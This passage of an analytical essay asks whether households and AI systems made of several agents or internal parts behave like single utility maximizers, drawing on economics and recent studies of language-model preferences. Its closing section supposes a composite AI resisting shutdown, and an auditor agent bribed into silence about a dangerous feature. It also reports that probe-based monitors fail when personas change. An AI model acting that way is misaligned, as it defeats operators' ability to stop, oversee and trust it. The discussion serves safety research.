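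They can avoid this by never settling for something worse than an option they turned down earlier. So after giving up the egg, they keep the album. This policy never makes them act against a preference if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can work out what they would do later.

But a policy that only looks back at rejected options doesn't help John and David, who may miss out on pepperoni because they refused anchovy. Thornley therefore proposed a more general rule, the Caprice Rule. The chooser rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence would end at least as well by every member's standards and better by at least one member's. The chooser may pick any of the remaining sequences. If John and David have mushroom and know they will be able to swap anchovy for pepperoni, then under this rule they accept the anchovy and make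 the swap. They don't need to sign anything or decide how anchovy ranks in general.

Thornley presents defenders of the contract argument with a dilemma. If the pair can foresee the later offer, they already get the pepperoni by following the Caprice Rule. If they can't, they won't know they missed anything, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. He compares them to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

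Wentworth answered that people often know something in between, as when John and David expect more offers without knowing which ones. Suppose they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, which gives them a one-in-four chance of swapping again for pepperoni. John's expected score would fall from 2 to 1.5, and David's would rise from 1 to 2.75. Thornley's rule lets them accept or refuse, because neither choice is better for both. If a plan covering many such offers would raise both scores, the rule requires them to follow it. The plans they compare already include anything they could achieve with a contract.

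Some of Thornley's critics want a stricter rule. They would reject any plan if another might turn out better and could never turn out worse, where an unranked outcome doesn't count as worse. This rule can lead in a circle, as a series of coin tosses shows:

- The album beats a toss that gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails.
- That toss beats the egg.
- The egg beats a toss that gives the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails.
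- That second toss beats the album.

Each comparison follows the stricter rule, so anyone who adopts the rule to avoid waste would end up with circular preferences, which money pumps exploit.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends a different restriction, that people must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the left-hand box also contains a dollar. People should then choose the left-hand box, even though it might hold the album and the dollar while the other box holds the egg. This rules out some choices, but it doesn't require anyone to rank the egg against the album.

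### Whether a good plan amounts to a utility function

Sami Petersen (2023) proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that incomplete preferences need not lead to waste. He distinguishes a chooser whose preferences never force a sure loss from one who never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A chooser with incomplete preferences can meet the second, stricter standard, even when the future is uncertain. To do so, at each step it considers the plans its preferences allow and rules out any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier step.

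Petersen also asked whether such a chooser gradually fills in its preferences as it makes more decisions. He argues that it doesn't if it foresees its options. His example is a mule that can't rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay. Anyone watching could predict where it will end up, but the mule still has no preference for hay. If new options appear unexpectedly, earlier choices can settle some later ones, but Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose the options fall into several groups, such as kinds of hay and kinds of water, and the chooser can rank options only within a group. It will then always be able to choose freely among at least one option from each group.

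In a comment on the article, Wentworth objected that Petersen had moved the problem to the initial choice of a plan. Once the chooser has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Someone who wants to predict what the system will do may not care that it could have picked another plan.

Wentworth and Petersen can both be right, because the answer depends on how much a single plan covers. For a household, it depends on whether the spouses plan once and keep to the plan. Suppose a couple can choose any of several plans, or toss a coin between them. If no available plan or coin toss would help one spouse without hurting the other, the chosen plan is on the Pareto frontier and maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. A plan for the whole marriage therefore has one set of weights, and the couple looks like a single maximizer. If the couple makes a separate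 plan each year, the weights may change from year to year, and no single utility function may fit all the plans.

### Promises that the members can't rely on

The contract argument predicts that couples will fix their weights, because a couple whose weights swing can lose as much as 12% of its consumption. Couples in general don't do this. Some American couples' weights move after news about wages, and Kenyan husbands kept small windfalls for themselves. The prediction may still be right for the many American couples whose weights didn't move.

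The weak point is the second premise, that members will sign any contract that helps them all. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members can make any agreement they like and that bargaining doesn't break down. They ask economists who deny that markets act like a single agent, "why ain't you rich yet?" A third party could arrange any contract that would benefit everybody and take a share of the gains.

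For marriages, one answer is that a third party can't easily enforce such a contract. To hold a couple to fixed weights, a court would have to know what each spouse consumes, how hard each works at home and what each gave up years ago. Soares's pepper example avoids this problem because Alice can pay Bob at once, but a wife who gives up her career has to rely on a promise.

Irreversible choices make this worse. If two people on a desert island expect a rescue boat with room for one, neither will agree in advance that the other should have the place. They might agree to toss a coin, but the loser would then have a strong reason to fight for the place. They can't balance out the result over later trips, as John and David can over many evenings.

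A defender of the contract argument could reply that an impossible trade isn't a missed gain. If the people on the island will never get a second boat, no contract about one could help them. But a defender who says this accepts that a group may have no further contract to sign and still lack a single utility function. A couple under limited commitment can be in this position, since they have already made every improvement they can enforce.

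The argument is more convincing for groups that can make binding agreements. Members of such a group who foresee a harmful swing in power have a strong reason to prevent it. How closely a real group resembles a single maximizer then depends on how well its members can check and enforce each other's promises.

### When binding agreements produce one maximizer

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what the group's utility function must look like if it has one. Suppose that each spouse, and the couple as a whole, maximizes expected utility and that all of them assign the same probabilities to events. Suppose also that whenever both spouses are indifferent between two gambles, so is the couple. Then the couple's utility must be

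U = w_A u_A + w_B u_B + c

where w_A, w_B and c are fixed numbers.

The couple's utility from a gamble can depend only on the expected utilities it gives the two spouses. If two gambles gave the same pair of expected utilities, both spouses would be indifferent between them, and so would the couple. We can write this as U = F(u_A, u_B).

If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each spouse's expected utility is the average of what the two gambles offer, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails. The couple's expected utility is the same weighted average of what the two gambles offer the couple. So the value of F at a weighted average is always the same weighted average of its values. The graph of such a function is flat, so F is a weighted sum of the spouses' utilities plus a constant. If the couple also favours any change that helps one spouse and doesn't hurt the other, we can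 take both weights to be positive.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group maximizes expected utility, so it doesn't show that a group will do so. The argument about plans partly fills this gap. If the spouses have the same beliefs and can bind themselves to an efficient plan for everything that might happen, they act as if they maximized a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Something else, such as a bargain or a shared idea of fairness, still has to set those weights.

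Some groups may not want to behave this way. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group might strictly prefer tossing a coin to naming a winner. If the two people on the island count equally, Harsanyi's formula gives the same score to saving either of them and to tossing a coin between them. They might reasonably think a coin toss is fairer, and even give up some food to toss one. If they care about the fairness of the procedure for its own sake, their individual utilities can include it, but those utilities then depend on how the group chose as well as on what each person got.

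### When the members disagree about the facts

A binding agreement doesn't lead to fixed weights if the spouses have different beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell note that John and David might then be unable to find probabilities for their promises that are acceptable to both, although they could also make bets or insure each other. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell worked out what an efficient agreement looks like in this case.

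Suppose the couple has to plan for several possible events. Let P_A(s) be the probability that the wife gives to event s, and P_B(s) the probability that the husband gives to it. Each judges the plan by his or her own beliefs, so an efficient plan maximizes

w_A Σ P_A(s)u_A(s) + w_B Σ P_B(s)u_B(s)

where Σ adds up the terms for all the events. The couple can choose what to do in each event separately. When s happens, the plan should therefore maximize

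w_A P_A(s)u_A + w_B P_B(s)u_B

Each spouse's original weight is multiplied by the probability he or she gave to what happened, so whoever predicted events better gains power. Critch and Russell prove this for long sequences of observations and decisions.

For example, suppose the couple with the heating and the car plan a month's purchases before they know the prices. They start with equal weights, but she is 90% sure that heating will be the expensive good and he is 90% sure that trips will be. An efficient plan gives her a weight of 0.9 if heating is expensive and 0.1 if trips are. Judging by their own beliefs, they both prefer this plan to a constant weight of 0.5, by about as much as they would value having 13% more of everything. Yet the plan leads to the same purchases that gave a money pump index of 11%.

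In effect, the spouses have bet power on which prices will occur. An outsider who thinks the two sets of prices are equally likely would say both spouses have made a mistake. But neither can be persuaded to accept a constant weight unless their beliefs change first. Whether the couple accepts avoidable losses therefore depends on whose probabilities we use.

The shifts can also accumulate. Suppose she thinks each week has a 60% chance of rain, he thinks 50%, neither changes their mind, and it rains in 60% of weeks. If they start with equal weights, then under an efficient agreement her weight reaches about 0.73 after 50 weeks and more than 0.99 after 250. By then the couple acts almost exactly as she would on her own. If they instead learned from the weather and came to agree, the weights would stop shifting sooner, and the couple would act like a single maximizer from then on.

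Differing beliefs also complicate the evidence about commitment. If each spouse is unusually optimistic about his or her own career, an efficient agreement gives the wife more say after she gets an unexpected pay rise, because she thought it more likely than her husband did. The change would last, so past pay rises would continue to affect the couple's decisions. Full commitment between spouses with different beliefs could therefore look like limited commitment between spouses with the same beliefs.

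### A general result about groups

In the debate over markets, both sides needed to know whether economists had proved that groups generally lack a utility function. Two people from the AI safety community searched the literature on representative agents, where economists ask whether one consumer can stand in for many. They found no result general enough to settle the question, and offering a reward for such a result had not produced one either. The closest was a proof that a market's utility function couldn't take a certain restricted form. The terminology may have made the search harder, since economists often use "representative agent" to mean a typical or average person.

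In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that if a market has at least as many consumers as goods, its total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, so it need not look like one person's demand. But their theorem doesn't cover small groups, or what an efficient group does when its members' power changes.

SR1 partly fills this gap. If two people choose efficiently, their compensated responses to prices can depart from symmetry only through the terms aᵢbⱼ, where aᵢ measures how purchases respond to the wife's power and bⱼ how her power responds to prices. A single utility function requires

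aᵢbⱼ = aⱼbᵢ

for every pair of goods. This holds if power doesn't affect purchases or if prices don't affect power. Otherwise, the numbers b₁, …, bₙ must be proportional to a₁, …, aₙ, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Even then, the couple could still buy more of a good after a compensated rise in its price, as the couple with the heating did, which no single utility function allows.

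Economists have a general description of how an efficient group of two people who buy enough goods can depart from a single utility function. It covers choices made at one time, with known prices and a fixed budget, and it places weaker restrictions on larger groups.

SR1 also leaves open whether the members could have agreed to keep their power from changing. If they share beliefs and bind themselves to fixed weights before they know the prices, every bⱼ is zero and the matrix is symmetric. The Canadian couples who violated symmetry but not SR1 behaved like people who had made no such agreement, although differences between couples could also have contributed to the result.

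## What the household case implies for AI systems

The household evidence suggests an argument about AI:

1. Some groups waste little and have no single utility function.
2. Some capable AI systems may be groups of this kind.
3. Pressure to avoid waste need not unify an AI system any more than it unifies a household.

If all three claims are true, a capable AI system could avoid most losses without acting as if it maximized one utility function.

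*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that expected utility theory is only a weak guide to how AI systems will behave. The veto committee and Petersen's theorem already support the first claim, at least as a claim about what is possible.

The evidence about real groups is weaker, because free-riding might explain why the Canadian couples passed the tests for efficiency. Gauthier calls Pareto efficiency a minimal condition for rationality in a group. That may be a good reason to assume efficiency, but it doesn't show that families achieve it. Couples whose weights shift can also lose a good deal over time. Households therefore support the narrower claim that a group whose members can't enforce promises may do as well as it can and still lack a single utility function.

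### Systems of several agents

A developer can build an AI system out of several agents, such as one that writes code and another that checks it for security flaws. The developer knows who the members are, having written their instructions. If the agents pursue different goals and the outcome depends on which has more influence, the system is a composite in the same sense as a couple.

Not every group of agents fits this description. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), the experimenters wrote 20 personas and gave ten of them to each group. Having personas affected how the groups worked, but which personas a group had made no clear difference. A couple's purchases, by contrast, depend on what the particular husband and wife want. The personas may have mainly helped the agents divide up the work. But the experiments measured performance and coordination, so they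 can't show what would happen if the members wanted different things.

*PEMAND* (2026) comes closer to a household. Language-model agents play family members, make separate proposals and negotiate until they agree. The aim is to predict what real families will decide, so the study doesn't test whether the agents' agreements are efficient or whether one utility function could explain them.

Efficiency should be easier to test in systems of AI agents than in families. Economists have to infer what each spouse wants, but a researcher can assign each agent a goal, score every available outcome by that goal, and check whether the group's choice was efficient. The main uncertainty is whether the agents pursue the goals they are assigned.

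### Parts inside one network

Nobody knows whether a single neural network has parts with preferences of their own. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe what such parts might look like. Each part i assigns a probability Pᵢ(o) to every possible output o, and its utility from that output is log Pᵢ(o). The network combines the parts like this:

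log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o) + constant

The weights β₁, …, βₙ add up to 1, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1 as well. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, so the weights play the same role as Pareto weights in a couple.

But this description fits every network that gives each possible output a nonzero probability. Lee and colleagues prove that one can split any such set of probabilities into any number of different parts. Suppose a network chooses equally often between two answers. It could contain two equally weighted parts, each favouring a different answer by 80 to 20. The network would choose equally often if the parts favoured their answers by 90 to 10, or if it had no parts at all. An economist studying a couple, by contrast, knows that there are two people before looking at what they buy.

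A stricter requirement would be that every part does better by its own utility in the network than it would alone. Lee and colleagues show that this is impossible with only two outputs, because making one answer more likely makes the other less likely, but possible with three or more. Suppose two parts each give the same compromise answer 88%, their own second choice 10% and the other part's second choice 2%. With equal weights, the network gives the compromise about 91% and each of the other answers about 5%. Both parts gain because the answer they agree on has become more likely. This requirement rules out some ways of splitting a network, but it doesn't show that any of the remaining parts are real.

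Evidence from inside networks is more informative. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and estimated a utility for each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these utilities from the model's internal activity.

A probe trained on the default assistant also predicted the preferences of other personas, though less accurately. An "evil" persona's preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's (a correlation of −0.15), but the probe's predictions still correlated with them at 0.24. Adding the pattern that the probe had found to Gemma's internal activity moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% across six personas. The researchers found no clear sign of a single agent with the same preferences beneath every persona.

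Personas are therefore plausible candidates for parts, although they share some machinery. But spouses want things at the same time and have to compromise, whereas a network may adopt only one persona at a time. If so, the network resembles a couple who take turns making every decision, which can cause losses over time.

### How consistently current models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could explain the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. For each pair they used, they asked the model 20 times which it preferred, switching the order halfway, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of picking x over y was as close as possible to

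Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the difference in average utility equals the square root in the denominator, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices that the researchers held back, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and their valuations of gambles were closer to expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

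The forced choice hides one kind of departure from a utility function, the inability to rank two outcomes. A model that can't rank them still has to answer A or B, so it may appear to consider them equally good. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also object that the format mixes genuine preferences with other influences on the answer.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences carry over to slightly different options. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had the model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this condition across all seven versions.

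| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason made every model more consistent, but the full-sized model did worse than Mini in both conditions. This counts against the claim that coherence rises with scale, at least within one family of models. The percentages are harder to interpret as a measure of coherence. A model fails if it chooses a better version even one time fewer in 20, but passes if it ignores the improvements. Someone with incomplete preferences might well ignore small improvements, as the mushroom lover did when offered olives on a pepperoni pizza, so passing doesn't show that a model's preferences are complete.

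Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice test on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. When the model had ranked that outcome highly, judges preferred its work in 51.2% of cases, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

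A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder to bring about the ones it ranks highly. The household evidence doesn't have this gap between ranking and behavior, because it concerns what families bought with limited money.

### When the task changes the trade-offs

The longer version of *Utility Engineering* reports tests that varied the language, the wording, the option labels and some surrounding text about software. These changes were meant to be superficial. If a network has parts, changing something that might affect which part prevails would reveal more.

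In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no stated task. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed more. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.69 for the smaller Llama model.

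Some of this variation must be noise, since the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if nothing has changed. But noise probably isn't the main explanation. In a related experiment on how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ranks countries, changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model chose its words.

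The pattern resembles a couple who agree about the most important things but make different trade-offs depending on who has more say. But a single person with stable values might also write different things in a school essay and on Reddit, because the readers expect different things. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers that the user wants.

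Tests with budgets, which are closer to the household tests, give mixed results. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that GPT-3.5's choices were almost perfectly consistent with a single utility function, but the tasks had only two goods and few budgets. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which giving a model a persona such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made its choices less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes models as coherent about economic content, but separately considers whether they ignore economically irrelevant features. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that one stable utility function, measured in dollars, cannot reproduce the average of a model's numerical judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that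 such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the larger models discounted the future hyperbolically, as a couple does when it averages the preferences of two people who differ in patience. But individual people discount in a similar way, and a model could have learned the pattern from their writing.

Current models are therefore fairly consistent within one context and less so across contexts. This fits a composite with shifting weights, but it also fits a single agent that adapts to its audience.

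### Whether training would unify the parts

A developer can set a model's preferences from outside. No outsider has that much control over a couple, who have to agree on how much weight each partner's preferences get. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose as the assembly's members did. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The members disagreed with one another, but the training combined their views into one set of targets.

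Developers could also train against inconsistency directly. Andrews proposes giving a model invented budgets and penalizing choices that no single utility function could explain. One penalty is 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index. In calculating the index, an alternative counts as affordable only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the chooser spent. The index is the largest e at which the choices no longer contradict each other. The couple with the heating and the car could have bought the other month's bundle for £89 of their £100, so their index is 0.89 and the penalty is 0.11.

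Like the money pump index, this penalty can be zero when both spouses lose and positive when neither does. So this kind of training would push a system towards a single utility function whether or not its inconsistencies caused any loss.

AI agents may also be better than spouses at keeping promises. They might inspect each other's code, or hand their shared budget to a program that carries out whatever they agreed. The developer could also replace them with one agent trained to maximize a weighted sum of their goals. According to the contract argument, members who can make binding agreements will tend to fix their weights, so a group of AI agents could become a single maximizer more easily than a couple could. This depends on whether the agents can verify what they need to know. If they are neural networks, reading their code may not reveal what they will do in a new situation.

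Other features of training could keep the weights from settling. Suppose developers train a model to write both news articles and video scripts, and grade each piece separately. If the graders reward caution in the articles and boldness in the scripts, the model may learn to weigh risks differently in each. That mismatch could hurt a project that involves both, but no grader would see the harm. Training on whole projects with a shared budget would penalize the mismatch, so the pressure for consistency depends partly on how much of a system's work developers reward as a unit.

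Even training for consistency might leave these differences in place. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role in each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that choices made in different roles should agree. A model trained this way could have one utility function as a weather forecaster and another as a financial adviser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building some tools like this, with preferences that are coherent for a particular job but don't add up to one utility function.

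The comparison with households doesn't settle whether pressure against waste would unify an AI system. Developers have stronger means of unifying a system than anyone has of unifying a couple, but they may not use them, and ordinary training may reward a system for behaving differently in different settings.

### A distribution-factor test for AI

One could apply the household tests directly to AI systems. No such test appears to have been published, so what follows is a proposal.

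The researcher needs at least two factors that might change which part prevails without changing the options. In a system of several agents, these could be which agent speaks first and which writes the final decision. In a single network, they could be an assigned persona and the kind of document the model is writing.

Suppose a builder agent and an auditor agent divide 100 hours of computing time among four jobs. The first row of the table shows how the hours change when the auditor writes the final plan instead of the builder. If the agents are efficient and speaking first matters only because it gives an agent more say, letting the auditor speak first must change the hours in the same proportions as in that row.

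| | New features | Testing | Security | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor writes the final plan | −20 | +10 | +8 | +2 |
| Auditor speaks first, a result that passes | −10 | +5 | +4 | +1 |
| Auditor speaks first, a result that fails | −10 | +9 | 0 | +1 |

This is the proportionality test that economists have applied to couples. It needs at least three jobs, because with only two, every hour added to one is taken from the other and the proportions always match. A researcher could also vary how much computing time each job needs, which is like changing prices, and test SR1 with five or more jobs.

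Trhlik and colleagues have published data that could be used for a first attempt on single networks, including over 1.2 million choices and the utilities they estimated in each of five contexts. If a model has two parts with fixed preferences and the context changes only their weights, all five sets of utilities should be mixtures of the same two, apart from noise. If they aren't, the model has more than two parts or the context does something besides changing the weights.

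The second possibility is a serious obstacle. Moving child benefit from a husband to a wife presumably doesn't change what either of them likes, but telling a model to act as an auditor may create new preferences or simply change what the user has asked for. A persona may also change what the model believes. As a partial solution, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then estimate which costs would best explain the decision. Repeating this with each persona would help show whether the persona had changed the model's beliefs or its trade-offs.

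AI systems also have no counterpart to the single people who served as a control in the Canadian study. In a system of several agents, a researcher can give the same job to one agent alone. This is a closer comparison than economists have, since they compare couples with other people, but the agent may itself be a composite. In a single network, nobody knows how to isolate a part and have it choose alone.

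The number of parts is also unknown. With m parts, efficiency restricts the effects of small changes in power only if the researcher has at least m factors and m + 1 jobs, so ten parts would require at least ten factors and eleven jobs. This may be feasible, since it is easy to ask a model thousands of questions. But as with households, efficiency rules out nothing once there are as many parts as goods, so a researcher who could add another part after each failed test would never have to give up the hypothesis.

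Passing the proportionality test would not establish that a system has two parts either. A single agent with one adjustable trait, such as caution, would pass if both factors changed its choices by changing that trait. Agents that free-ride on each other, as some couples do, would also pass. Assigning the goals and measuring waste directly would therefore be better for systems of several agents. For single networks, the test would be more useful for rejecting simple accounts of how context affects choices than for proving that parts exist.

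### What an efficient composite would mean for safety

A system without a single utility function could still be capable and hard to stop. Suppose a system contains a builder that wants to add features and an auditor that wants to find flaws. They disagree about how to use almost all the computing time, but neither can pursue its goal if the operators switch the system off. A group that weighs both goals will therefore prefer to keep running, whatever the two agents' relative power. If the group is efficient, it also won't waste resources on internal conflict while it tries to stay on.

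Disagreement among the parts of a system may not protect its operators. One part could warn them about another, but an efficient group may be able to prevent this by giving the dissenting part more of what it wants. If the auditor would report a dangerous feature, the builder could offer it extra hours for testing in exchange for silence. The operators would be safer if the parts couldn't make such bargains, so some inefficiency inside the system might be in the operators' interest.

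There is little evidence that current models behave like this. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their values, but they based this on the models' answers about hypothetical outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to doubt that such answers predict what a model will do.

However, a composite would be harder to evaluate. Trhlik and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare preventing an AI's self-modification with preventing one human death in each of seven world regions. The model ranked preventing self-modification above preventing a death for six of the seven regions when it was writing a school essay, for two when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Most such studies test models only without a stated task, so they would have missed this.

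Monitoring a network's internal activity has a similar problem. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, the probe scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones under the default assistant, and higher under the evil persona. A monitor that took a high score to mean a task was harmless could therefore fail when the persona changed.

Making a system more consistent might make it easier to predict, but would not improve its goals. Andrews points out that a model could pass every test of rationality and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. If training turned a divided system into a single maximizer, what it maximized would depend on which preferences had the most weight when training fixed them.
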